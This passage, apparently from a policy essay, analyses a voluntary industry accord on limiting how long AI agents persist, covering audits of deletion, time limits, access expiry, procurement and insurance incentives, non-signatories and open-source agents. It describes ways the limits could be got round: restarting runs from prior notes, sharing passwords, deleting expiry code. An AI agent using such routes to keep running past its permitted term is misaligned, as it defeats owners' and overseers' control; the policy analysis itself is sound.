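A rival can easily check a company's defaults by opening an account to see whether memory is on, which takes minutes, or by giving an agent a task and seeing whether it still runs after 90 days. Deletion is much harder to check, because if a company promises to erase memories after a year, an outsider cannot tell whether copies remain on its servers. Europeans can request a copy of their data, as the participants in the study by Dash and colleagues did, but they depend on the company to answer fully. If the companies allow it, the auditors that the accord's signatories have promised to hire could inspect the servers.

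A company can obey a limit on how long an agent may run and still defeat its purpose by restarting the task. If companies agreed that no agent may run for more than 24 hours without renewal, always-on agents could comply for years without any changes, because they usually work in much shorter runs, each continuing from notes left by the previous one.

A workable rule would have to apply to the task and its stored records rather than to the process. It could count a new run as a continuation if the run uses an earlier run's notes to pursue the same goal, though companies would disagree about when a goal has changed. Limiting the agent's access avoids some of that disagreement. If the owner's email provider ends the agent's access after 90 days, restarting the agent does not restore it, however the agent describes its goal. The email provider has no stake in keeping the agent running, unless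 it also sells agents, as Google and Microsoft do. Owners can get around the limit by giving the agent their password, which NIST's specialists say is already common.

### Whether buyers and rivals would join

Business customers can make a voluntary standard a condition of sale. Many refuse to buy cloud software without a SOC 2 report, a security audit that no general law requires. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence procurement standards. Businesses have reason to want expiry dates on agents' access, because an agent may keep its access after the employee who set it up has left. Insurers could ask for expiry dates too. AIUC, an American startup, already insures companies' agents after auditing them against its own standard. Procurement and insurance requirements do little for someone with a $20 subscription, who has no purchasing department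 and probably no insurance for an agent's mistakes.

Membership is the hardest condition to meet. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Both sell services for building or running agents. No Chinese company signed the accord either. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could add members and a rule on persistence later. A pledge on persistence would be most useful where penalties are high enough for each company to keep the limit if it expects its rivals to.

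No agreement among companies can bind open-source agents. Anyone who runs OpenClaw can delete an expiry date from the code, and volunteer developers would lose no sales by ignoring the agreement. An industry norm could still withstand some of this competition, because most people do not want to maintain software on their own computer. A company that adopted a 90-day renewal would lose mainly the customers who are willing to do so. The greater danger is a commercial service that hosts an open-source agent, removes the limit and makes the agent as easy to use as a Dot.
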